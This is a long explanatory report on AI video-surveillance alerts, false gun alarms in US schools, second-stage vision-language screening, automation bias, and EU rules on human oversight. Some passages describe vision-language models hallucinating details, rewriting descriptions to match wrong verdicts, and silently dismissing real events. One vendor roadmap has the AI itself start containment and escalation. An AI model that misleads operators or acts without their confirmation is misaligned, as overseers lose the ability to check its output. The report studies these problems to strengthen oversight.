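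A single image also leaves out evidence that a few more seconds of video might provide, such as the boy lowering the instrument or talking to a friend. Manchester's operators seemed to wait for more evidence before judging a scene, but a reviewer who believes a shooting may be about to start is under pressure to decide quickly. A reviewer at company headquarters also probably didn't know that it was dress-up day, which anyone at the school would have known.

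ZeroEyes also wants its reviewers to forward uncertain cases. According to Alaimo, schools and police ask the company to send an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". Suppose ignoring a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as responding to a clarinet. Under the earlier rule for acting on an alert, the reviewer should forward any picture with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing a gun. A reviewer who is 99% sure the object is a clarinet should still send the alert, even though 99 out of 100 such alerts would be false.

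So a reviewer can do what ZeroEyes asks and still pass on many false alerts. Hiring people with better eyesight or more experience would help only if they could be almost certain about pictures that leave current reviewers in doubt. The company already recruits people with military or police experience because, Alaimo says, they stay calm and are good at identifying guns.

Still, there is a good reason to ask reviewers to forward anything doubtful, even if it is a crude measure. Reviewers who see hundreds of umbrellas and toy guns for every real weapon could easily start to dismiss true alerts, as the airport screeners did.

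Whether the bar is too low depends on how disruptive a needless response is, and therefore on what follows a forwarded alert. In Baltimore County, the alert was supposed to take three officials a minute or two, which is not long for a second opinion. At Lawton Chiles, it put a school full of children into lockdown and brought armed officers into the building. If that is ten times as disruptive, the bar should rise from 0.1% to 1%. A reviewer could therefore reasonably forward a picture in one district and hold back the same picture in the other.

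### ZeroEyes' defence and its critics

Alaimo of ZeroEyes told the Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," and added that it was better to send police than not. The superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended. The principal wrote to families asking them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the boy had told police he didn't know he was doing that.

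The parent, Kylee Ciullo, thought the school had been unfair to ZeroEyes by not mentioning the costume. Families who had heard only about a musical instrument joked that a tuba would shut everything down. Ciullo's complaint is reasonable, because a boy in camouflage and a tactical vest who seems to be aiming at a door is a much better reason for an alert than a boy carrying a clarinet.

But if an alert about a clarinet counts as a success, as the company argues, it is hard to think of a false alert that would count as a failure, and the company can't learn from failures it doesn't recognise. ZeroEyes says that its product is used in 48 states and has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. These figures don't show the system's precision, which depends on the number of false alerts over the same period, or its sensitivity, which depends on the number of guns it missed.

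Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who has studied school security, argues that the human check is weaker than it sounds. He says that if people get a computer alert that there is a gun and that seconds may be critical, they will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and the airport screeners erred in the other direction. But the screeners' images showed nobody in immediate danger, and no employer had told them to escalate whatever they weren't sure about, so Marlow's prediction seems right for the conditions in which ZeroEyes' reviewers work.

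Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which advises schools, warns that false reports can cause alarm fatigue and that armed police looking for a shooter in a school are dangerous in themselves. Sending them as a precaution therefore carries its own risk. At Kenwood, one officer allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

David Riedman, who founded a database of school shootings, says these products are unproven but that companies market them as providing certainty. Riedman worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023 before the company ended his job, so he knows the business but may not be impartial. In at least one earlier case, in 2023, a high school in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes falsely reported a person with a rifle.

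### Getting the correction to the people who act

At Kenwood, the officials with the authority to decide made the right decision 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, according to the district's timeline. More accurate reviewers in the safety office would have changed nothing, because the people who acted never learned of the decision. Officers apparently still had not received the correction when they approached four teenagers. At Lawton Chiles, the company's reviewers made the wrong decision, and better judgement or more information at that stage could have prevented the incident. The officer there did receive the correction before finding the boy.

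If the allegation about Omnilert's reviewers is true, Kenwood had both problems: the company's check missed the error, and the district's check caught it but the result was not communicated successfully.

Baltimore County responded mainly with training. It retrained administrators in November 2025, and said it would add reminders about the alerts to its annual safety training and remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general wanted training twice a year, and wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. Using the app seems more useful than the extra training, provided it shows a cancellation on top of the picture. People would then see the cancellation however far they zoomed in, and it would appear in any later screenshot.

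The district could also delay alerts to people who have no decision to make. Principals would receive an alert only after the safety office had validated it or two minutes had passed without a review. Under that rule, the Kenwood principal would probably never have seen this one. But a principal might lose up to two minutes in a real emergency. An exception for the most alarming pictures would reduce that risk, though the clarinet image might have qualified for it.

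The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes changes for the police. Cancellations would go automatically into the dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers. Dispatchers would also tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. The last proposal is probably the best, because it would work whichever route the alert took, including a forwarded screenshot. But it depends on callers saying that their information comes from an alert, and the report of a "suspicious person with a weapon" may not have made that clear.

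The group also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule would need an exception for anyone who sees a gun in person. A cancellation means only that reviewers found no gun in certain pictures, so it shouldn't stop a teacher who sees one in the car park from calling the police.

Checking an alert need not delay the police much, if at all. At Kenwood, the review took about two minutes, and officers arrived six minutes after the principal's report. A district worried about losing time could send officers at once and review the footage while they drive, as long as someone can reach them with the result. Lockdowns are harder to postpone because the first seconds matter most.

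None of this would reduce the number of false alerts. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's software reportedly sent a false gun alert at Parkville High School in the same county, and students had to move elsewhere, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baltimore County Public Schools community*.

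## Alerts screened and explained by a second AI model

A school district or control room can reduce the false alerts people receive by having a second AI model check each alert first. The first model, the detector, has to be fast and use little computing power because it analyses video from every camera all the time. The second model examines only the scenes that the detector flags, so it can be larger and slower. It is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a clip, describe what happens in it, and dismiss the alert.

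If it dismisses a real event, the operator never gets the chance to correct it.

### How Cerberus screens a scene

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) built Cerberus, an anomaly detector of this kind. On their hardware, a VLM took 8.5 seconds to process ten frames, far too slow for live video. CLIP, a simpler model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, took 0.8 seconds. Cerberus therefore uses CLIP as a fast filter and sends the VLM only what looks suspicious.

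Before the system goes live, the VLM describes ordinary footage from the site, and a language model condenses the descriptions into about ten rules for what is normal there. The researchers add 339 labels for all kinds of actions from another dataset. They expect an abnormal scene to resemble some of these labels more than it resembles the site's rules. Supervisors can also add rules in plain language, such as a ban on cycling at night.

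During live use, the software discards frames in which nothing moves. CLIP then finds the five rules or labels that best match each remaining frame, and the software computes

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅,

where each s is the similarity between the frame and one text, and w is +1 for a normal rule and −1 for an action label. If all five similarities are 0.3, a frame that matches four rules and one label scores 0.9, while one that matches one rule and four labels scores −0.9. Frames with low scores go to the VLM, which describes them in words. Another program scores the description against the same rules and labels, and this score decides whether the frame counts as abnormal.

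The filter saves a lot of time and reduces accuracy only slightly. In a set of university campus scenes, CLIP alone would rank an abnormal frame above a normal one 68% of the time, the VLM alone 84%, and the two together 83%.

However, the whole system caught only 48% of the abnormal frames in the campus footage and 41% in a harder dataset. The researchers had set the filter to keep more than 95% of abnormal frames, so most of the loss must have come from the VLM's descriptions or the final scoring. Missing this many frames is less serious than it sounds, because an event usually lasts many frames and the system needs to catch only some of them. The VLM was small by current standards, and a better one would probably miss less.

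Precision was 89% on the campus footage, where 42% of frames were abnormal, and 68% on the harder dataset, where 17% were. If only 1% of frames had been abnormal and the system had made errors at the same rates, about one in ten flagged frames would have been abnormal in either dataset.

### What screening does to the numbers

The detector at the hypothetical site with 100 cameras sends 864 false alerts and 0.225 true ones a day. If a second model removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones, the operator receives 8.6 false alerts and 0.214 true ones a day. About one alert in 41 is then true, instead of one in 3,800.

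If the operator recognises 90% of the true alerts, total sensitivity is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77.

The site would miss about 21 of its 91 real events a year.

Screening alerts with a second model is much better than raising the detector's threshold. A threshold that allowed ten false alerts a day cut sensitivity to 56% before the operator saw any alerts. The second model keeps it at 85.5% with slightly fewer false alerts. Screening could also increase the number of events the site catches. To match this without screening, the operator would have to recognise 85.5% of the true alerts while dismissing 864 false ones a day. That seems unlikely, since the airport screeners in Huegli and colleagues' experiment acted on at most 58% of true alerts when a quarter of all alerts were true.

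For the same reason, 90% may be too optimistic even after screening. If the operator acted on 58% of the true alerts, total sensitivity would be only about 50%. The remaining false alerts would also be the harder ones to judge, like the clarinet. The 99% figure has to apply to clips the detector has already wrongly flagged, not to ordinary ones.

A filter loses fewer real events when it has several chances to recognise each one. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested a series of checks on a fire and smoke detector. On still images, the checks reduced the false alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but sensitivity fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. On video, where the software could compare several frames, false alarms fell from 52% to 4% and the system kept 23 of 24 real events. The method suits a fire that burns for minutes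 better than a theft that takes two seconds, because the theft gives the software fewer frames to compare.

### Four months in a mine

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage system on ten cameras in an underground mine. A fast detector discarded frames without people. A vision-language model then identified any violations of 35 safety rules in the remaining frames, and a person had to confirm every result before it entered the record. Meanwhile, the mine's inspectors watched the same cameras as usual.

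Over four months, the mine confirmed 96 violations. The system alone found 64, the inspectors alone found 7, and both found the other 25. The comparison favours the system somewhat, because it ran day and night while the inspectors covered 18 hours a day.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much the system missed, which the French experiment could not provide. The system detected 25 of the 32 violations that inspectors found, or 78%, although with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 61% to 89%. These figures may be too high, because violations that are easy for inspectors to notice may also be easy for the software to detect.

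### Screening in commercial products

Companies already use Ambient.ai's Pulsar, a vision-language model, to monitor their cameras. *Introducing Ambient Pulsar* (Barra, 2025) reports that the model processes more than 500,000 hours of video a day and follows behaviour over time instead of judging single frames. Barra, who works for Ambient.ai, describes the operator's job as making decisions and managing crises. But in the last of the five stages on the company's roadmap, the AI itself starts containment and escalation, which would be full automation.

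The company claims to reduce false alarms by up to 95%, and its white paper *Ambient Pulsar* claims 81% accuracy on real-world threats. Neither figure shows how many real events the software dismisses. A 95% reduction would still leave 43 false alerts a day at the hypothetical site. Milestone, another supplier, says its plug-in could reduce operators' alarm fatigue by up to 30%, according to SDM's *Milestone Systems Launches GenAI Plug-In for XProtect* (2025). That figure is even harder to interpret, because "alarm fatigue" could mean the number of alerts or how tired operators feel.

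The chip company NVIDIA, which worked with Milestone on the plug-in, publishes more detail about its own software in *Alert Verification Microservice*. The software takes an alert from a detector, retrieves the clip and sends it to a VLM with a question written for that type of alert. It then stores a verdict of "confirmed" or "rejected" with the model's reasoning, or "unverified" if an error prevented the check.

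A warehouse example in NVIDIA's *Alerting Service* shows why a second model can be useful. The detector sends an alert whenever a pedestrian and a forklift come close together, which happens constantly in an ordinary aisle. The second model, a VLM, must then determine whether the forklift would have hit or nearly hit the pedestrian if the pedestrian had stood still. A simple distance rule can't do this because it ignores where the forklift is going.

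### How real events get dismissed

In the same example, the model has to reject an alert if it can't see well enough to judge. This is a poor rule for a safety system, since a pedestrian half hidden behind a shelf may be in more danger than one in plain view. It would be safer to send such clips to a person.

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a vision-language model whether a frame shows, for example, fighting. If the answer is not a clear yes or no, the software records it as "Unclear" and sends no alert. The most reliable of the four models tested reduced review time by more than 85%. The test videos all came from a collection of crimes and accidents, but that model flagged something in only about two thirds of them. In some of the others, the event may have happened out of view.

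VLMs also seem biased towards innocent explanations. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that they often miss crimes in surveillance video and describe them in milder terms, partly because their training data contains far more ordinary scenes than crimes.

The system described in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) can drop events without assessing them. At most two events can wait for the language model that writes the alerts, and if the queue is full, the software drops the next one without notifying anyone. This could easily happen when several things go wrong at once, which is when an operator most needs the alerts.

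### Auditing the dismissals

Computer security teams face the same problem with alerts about network attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the goal of filtering as minimising

P(dismissed | real attack)

while still dismissing at least a chosen share of all alerts. The survey recommends cautious thresholds because wrongly dismissing an attack costs far more than passing on a harmless alert. A surveillance site could reverse the two parts by fixing the largest acceptable share of dismissed real events and then removing as many false alerts as that allows. Either way, somebody has to measure how many real events the second model dismisses.

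Reviewing a random sample of dismissals is not enough to find the real events among them. At the hypothetical site, the second model dismisses about 312,000 alerts a year, of which only about four are real events. Someone who reviewed 20 random dismissals every day would have roughly a 10% chance of finding any of the four in a year.

If a reviewer checked 3,000 random dismissals and found no real events, that would prove little. The site could be 95% confident only that fewer than one in 1,000 dismissals involved a real event. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean 312 dismissed events a year, more than three times as many as actually occur.

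The random sample is still worth taking because it would quickly reveal a serious fault, such as a camera whose alerts the model always rejects. To find rarer mistakes, reviewers should focus on clips the model rated unclear and on types of event that would be especially bad to miss. Outside records such as police reports can also help, but staged events give the most direct measurement of how often the second model keeps alerts it should keep. If the detector flags 100 staged events and the second model keeps 95, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%.

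### What an alert can show

Once an alert passes the second model's screening, the operator needs enough information to judge it quickly. Each kind of information helps with a different part of the decision.

| Shown with the alert | What it helps the operator do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of the event | Spot an obvious mistake, such as a wall classed as luggage | Leaves out how the event began |
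| Earlier footage | See who left a bag, or whether two people arrived together | Takes longer to watch |
| Location | Find the scene and send the nearest guard | A mark on the picture can distract from everything else in it |
| Confidence score | Decide which alert to check first | Misleads if it is not calibrated |
| Reason for the alert | Judge whether the rule makes sense in this case | A model's stated reason may not be what caused the alert |
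| Written description | Understand the event quickly and pass it on by radio | May include things that did not happen |

Playing the clip is an operator's best protection against errors in the VLM's text. With the default settings in NVIDIA's service, the VLM receives only five frames of each clip, so it could miss a shove or a snatch that happens between two frames but that an operator can see in the full clip.

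The service can also produce a detailed description, but only after the VLM confirms the event. The sample prompt for a traffic collision is to describe "this collision event", including estimated speeds and visible damage. The model is therefore told that a collision happened even if the confirmation was wrong, and the extra details could make that mistake more convincing.

VLMs sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. Piehl and Ye (2026) acknowledge in *LATERN* that their system for explaining unusual events can still hallucinate, even though it checks explanations against the evidence. They say that people must make the final judgement.

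### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation gives the operator something to check, but it also makes the alert more persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both effects with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with an AI model's help. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones.

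People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. The warehouse prompt requires the VLM to remove any contradiction between its description and its verdict. This may improve the verdicts, but if the VLM merely makes the text agree with a wrong verdict, the operator loses a clue to the error.

In surveillance, the source is the video clip, which is much quicker to check than a web page, provided the operator watches it before accepting the second model's explanation.

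*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judged a vision-language model's (VLM's) answers about pictures they could not check. In one example, a VLM wrongly said that a photograph was taken at noon and gave a plausible explanation based on shadows. The researchers had another model break each explanation into separate claims and check them against the picture. They also measured how well the explanation ruled out other answers. When participants saw a score combining the two measures, their accuracy in judging the VLM's answers rose by 11.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points.

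A surveillance system could do the same with a description such as "a man takes a phone from a woman's bag and runs away" by checking separately for the phone, the bag and the running. The checking model might make the same mistakes as the first, so it would be better to use a different kind of model.

Some people catch errors by reading explanations. In an experiment on assessing claims, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one participant described spotting faults in the AI's logic this way. But participants said they used the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), although the explanations could have helped more when it was wrong.

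A biased AI can mislead professionals too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, though this doesn't show that the explanations themselves made accuracy worse.

Showing operators both a marked picture and text may help if the two come from different models. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, and were doubly misled when both were wrong but agreed. For example, an operator who sees a box around a suitcase but reads about a person lying down has good reason to look again.

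None of these experiments used surveillance operators or rare events, but they suggest showing a description only after the operator has watched the clip, as with a mark on the picture.

### Storing operators' answers as feedback

Some systems use operators' decisions to improve the detector. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sends users a clip of five to ten seconds, and they mark whether it shows a real anomaly. The software stores a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and the developers use these labels to retrain the detector. Once one person has answered, the clip disappears from everyone else's queue.

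The researchers tested the detector on shoplifting footage with 40 real events. It detected 30, missed 10 and raised 11 false alarms, for a precision of 73% and a sensitivity of 75%. With only 40 events, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The test did not measure whether feedback from users' answers improved the detector.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence that feedback can work. Before the trial in the mine, safety inspectors corrected 500 examples in each of four rounds, concentrating on cases where the model was uncertain or wrong. The model's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.2%, while a version without the corrections stayed at about 70%. But the feedback came from trained inspectors reviewing selected clips rather than from busy operators clearing a queue.

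### How wrong answers could train the detector

Even a careful operator would produce poor training data at the hypothetical site. After screening, the operator receives about 78 true alerts and 3,150 false ones a year. An operator who recognises 90% of the true alerts and wrongly accepts 2% of the false ones would label 70 true alerts and 63 false ones as real events. Nearly half of the examples labelled as real events would therefore be ordinary scenes, and eight real events would be labelled as false alerts.

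The detector learns operators' consistent mistakes, whereas random ones add noise. For example, operators who accept doubtful alerts about teenagers more readily than similar alerts about adults would pass that prejudice on to the detector, as Macnish's imaginary operators did by filming mostly teenagers.

A yes-or-no answer can also be ambiguous. An operator might answer no because the software mistook a puddle for a bag, or because the bag was real but its owner had just come back. A no given for the second reason could teach the detector to ignore unattended bags. The three buttons at Willesden Green let operators mark invalid alerts separately from valid ones that needed no action.

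A detector retrained only on answers about its alerts can learn to send fewer false alerts, but it cannot learn to recognise a kind of theft it has always missed, because those answers do not cover events that never triggered an alert.

Cerberus has a similar problem, even without human error. When its VLM classifies a suspicious frame as normal, the system uses that frame to write new rules for the fast filter. If the VLM was wrong, the filter may start discarding similar scenes before the VLM can check them. Zheng and colleagues found that this feedback made the system faster with little effect on accuracy, but they tested only one round of it. They also tested feedback from users, but simulated the users with another AI model, so the results don't show how real operators' mistakes would affect the system.

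A site can limit the damage with independent second reviews and an "unsure" option. It should also keep a set of staged and independently confirmed events out of the training data, and test every new version of the detector on them before installing it.

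## European law on the human decision

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In video surveillance, those people would usually be the operators.

The requirement does not apply yet. For the kinds of system discussed here, it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)) postponed it to 2 December 2027 (European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would help suppliers comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025),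 updated that month).

### What an operator must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the amended text, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to do. These requirements would apply to a system that alerts an operator to a fight outside a station at night, if that system counts as high-risk.

The operator must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions. This might include knowing that the detector confuses hugs with fights and performs worse in the dark, and that two cameras outside the station are offline.

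The operator must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. This description leaves out the opposite error, in which operators dismiss true alerts, as the airport screeners did. It also fits less well when the system raises no alert, because a detector that misses a fight produces no output for the operator to doubt.

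Interpreting the output correctly requires knowing, for example, whether the detector's scores are calibrated for the station and whether a "fight" alert only means that somebody raised their arms.

The operator must be free to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Closing the alert is enough if nobody else has seen it. If the system has also alerted the guards, the operator's decision has to reach them, the step that failed at Kenwood High School.

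Finally, the operator must be able to intervene or stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". A detector is easy to switch off, but the station is then safe only if somebody watches the cameras instead. Operators who normally just respond to alerts may be out of practice at watching them.

The supplier must build these abilities into the system or tell the customer what to arrange. Article 26 requires the customer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The police officer in Cannes who received an alert every 30 seconds had the necessary authority but little of the necessary support.

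### When fight detection counts as high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give the clearest account of how these uses apply to cameras. The final version could differ, and the courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so small differences in what a fight detector is for can change its legal status. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a person check the output.

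| What the software is meant to do | High-risk under the draft? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fighting stance without identifying anyone | Generally not | It only reports a movement |
| Flag "aggressive posture" to predict who will start a fight | Yes | It infers anger from someone's body |
| Detect that part of a concert crowd is becoming aggressive | Yes | It infers emotions from faces, voices and movements |
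| Follow someone between cameras by the colour of their jacket | No | Clothing is not biometric data |
| Match a fighter's face against a database | Yes, where it is legal at all | It identifies people remotely |
| Decide when or where to send the police | Yes | It dispatches an emergency service |

The difference between the first two rows is narrow. Software that detects a fighting stance and software that detects an aggressive posture could use the same stick figures and measurements. The supplier defines the intended purpose and is the first to classify the system, which gives it a reason to describe the product as detecting movements rather than moods. Authorities can overrule the classification and fine a supplier that has misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

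A detector can therefore be high-risk even if it identifies nobody. EU data protection law treats data as biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification, but the AI Act's definition doesn't require this. Posture and movement can count as biometric data when software uses them to infer an emotion or an intention. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces (European Commission's *AI Act*), except for medical or safety reasons.

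Annex III also covers profiling by the police, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. An alert about a single fight probably wouldn't count as profiling, but a system that linked a person's past alerts to predict where they would next cause trouble probably would.

A supplier can claim an exemption for a system on the list if the system only performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files. This would be hard to argue for an alert because, according to the European Commission, software that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for a decision. An alert such as "possible fight, camera 12" is an evaluation of a specific case.

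Many of the detectors in earlier sections would therefore not need human oversight under Article 14, even if used in the EU. The draft places the detection of weapons and suspicious parcels outside the high-risk law enforcement uses. The classification depends mainly on what the software infers about people, and much less on how often it is wrong or the consequences of its errors. A system that measures the mood of a concert crowd is high-risk, while a gun detector generally is not, unless its purpose includes dispatching the police. Yet the gun detector can bring armed police to a child with a bag of crisps, while the crowd system may only lead to a few more stewards standing nearby.

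### Why two people must confirm a face but not a fight

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a passer-by from a database of faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people, one of whom can be the operator, have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, this is because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for people.

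Extending the rule to every alert would prevent many needless responses, but staff would also miss more true alerts. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each acts on 58% of true alerts and 13% of false ones, as the airport screeners did when devices were in trays. If both have to agree, staff respond to 34% of the true alerts and fewer than 2% of the false ones. If one is enough, they respond to 82% of the true alerts and 24% of the false ones.

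Requiring two reviewers to agree makes sense for a face match, because the main danger is that police stop the wrong person. Missing a fight is usually worse than sending a guard to check on a hug mistaken for a fight, if the guard can separate two people before one is badly hurt. A fight may also end before a second reviewer has looked, while a face match can often wait.

In practice, two reviewers would make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second would change the figures less than this. The Act requires them to verify a match separately, which matters because a reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed it is less likely to disagree.

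Lawmakers who consider the two-person rule disproportionate can exempt the police and border authorities from it. This weakens the protection where a mistake could do the most harm. Even with an exemption, the police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match made after the event.

### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to automated decisions, whether or not the AI Act classes the software as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

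Partial automation seems to avoid Article 22 because a person makes the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this less certain in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay debts. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA refused to give the details and argued that it only supplied information, while lenders made the decisions.

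The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but only SCHUFA knew how the score worked.

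### Could the same reasoning apply to an alert?

Suppose a shopping centre uses a fight detector, and its operators send guards to remove people after 97 of every 100 alerts. Being removed might be a significant enough effect for Article 22, though having an operator look at you again would not be. The alert also seems to determine the outcome about as reliably as SCHUFA's score did.

There are two good arguments against treating the alert as a decision. The operator can watch the clip, but the lender may have had little information besides the score. A fight alert also describes an event, whereas SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person. The comparison with SCHUFA is closer for a detector that rates how likely a particular shopper is to steal, or for an alert that reaches a guard as text without pictures.

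The 97% figure does not show whether operators are really deciding, because it does not separate real alerts from false ones. Operators at two sites could each approve 97 of 100 alerts. At the first, 95 alerts might show real fights, with the operators approving all of these and two of the five false ones. At the second, only 60 might be real, with the operators approving all 60 and 37 of the 40 false ones. The second group would reject so few false alerts that it is much harder to describe them as making the decision. RATP's operators in Paris dismissed nearly all their alerts, so they clearly did not let the software decide.

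In SCHUFA, the court did not draw this distinction, because it did not ask whether the banks were right to follow the scores. But European data protection authorities addressed token human checks in guidance they adopted in 2018. They advised that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and that whoever checks the output must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

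If Article 22 did apply, the shopping centre would need a law that authorises the decisions, because it has no relevant contract with people walking past its cameras and they have not explicitly consented. The easier solution would be to make sure that operators really check the alerts.

### Separate rules for the police

Directive 2016/680, often called the Law Enforcement Directive, applies instead of the GDPR when the police use personal data to prevent or investigate crime. Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect that person, unless a law allows such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene. Similarly, under the French statute on the Olympics, an alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual.

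The SCHUFA judgment interpreted the GDPR, so it does not automatically apply to police alerts, which fall under the Law Enforcement Directive. The wording of the two laws is close enough that a court could adopt the same reasoning. The court would then have to decide whether officers who receive a fight alert judge the scene for themselves or simply go to the location in the alert. Going to look at a scene probably isn't a decision about a particular person, but searching someone the software has marked might be.

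The law that applies depends on the task as well as the employer. A shop that watches for thieves on its own behalf falls under the GDPR, even if it later calls the police. If national law has given a private company public powers to prevent crime, the company can fall under the directive when it uses them. The AI Act defines a law enforcement authority in the same way.

### Green's case against oversight rules

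All these laws assume that having a person check the software's output makes the software safer to use. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenges this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that require such oversight and argued that people are generally unable to do the job the policies give them. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty or controversial software seem acceptable without fixing it, and let suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility when the software does harm.

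The surveillance cases give this argument some support. TfL at Willesden Green and Omnilert after the Kenwood incident both cited human review as a reason to worry less about the software, whether or not the reviewers could catch its mistakes.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

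The best reply is that imperfect oversight can still prevent many needless responses, as it did at RATP. Besides human oversight, the Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and data quality. Keeping a system in the high-risk category even if a person checks its output also prevents the kind of excuse that worries Green.

This reply is a stronger argument against abolishing oversight than against Green's proposal, which would keep human oversight where there is evidence that it works. Article 14 is weaker on this point. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but on automation bias it requires only that they can remain aware of the danger. An operator who knows about automation bias can still approve a false alert. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough and whether the law should regulate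 the risk itself.

Better software may not solve the problem either, since people tend to overlook the failures of a system that rarely fails. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, uses this point to criticise Article 14. The post goes too far in claiming that the article does not acknowledge such problems, since Article 14 mentions automation bias.

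### How to test whether oversight works

Airports already test screeners during ordinary shifts by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A control room could similarly add staged fights and harmless scenes to the operator's queue. The system would have to reveal that a clip was staged before anyone sent guards or called the police.

The site would need to record how many staged fights operators escalated and how many harmless scenes they dismissed. Either figure alone would be misleading, because an operator could get a perfect score on the first by escalating everything or on the second by dismissing everything. One harmless scene per eight-hour shift would provide about 90 a month. If operators dismissed 90 out of 100, the true dismissal rate would probably be between 83% and 94%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The staged fights would make real ones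 seem less rare, so operators might do somewhat better during the test than usual.

A second test could measure automation bias directly. Operators would judge clips of harmless scuffles, half labelled "fight, 95%" and half unlabelled. Each clip would carry the label for some operators and not for others. If operators escalated 10% of the unlabelled clips and 30% of the labelled ones, the label would account for the 20-percentage-point difference. The result would also help a court decide how strongly operators draw on the detector's output, which the court could not tell from their overall approval rate.

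Article 14 does not explicitly require tests like these, but without them a supplier would probably struggle to show that people can oversee its system effectively. If operators do badly, reminding them about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The site may have to send them fewer alerts, give them more time for each one, or stop using the detector.
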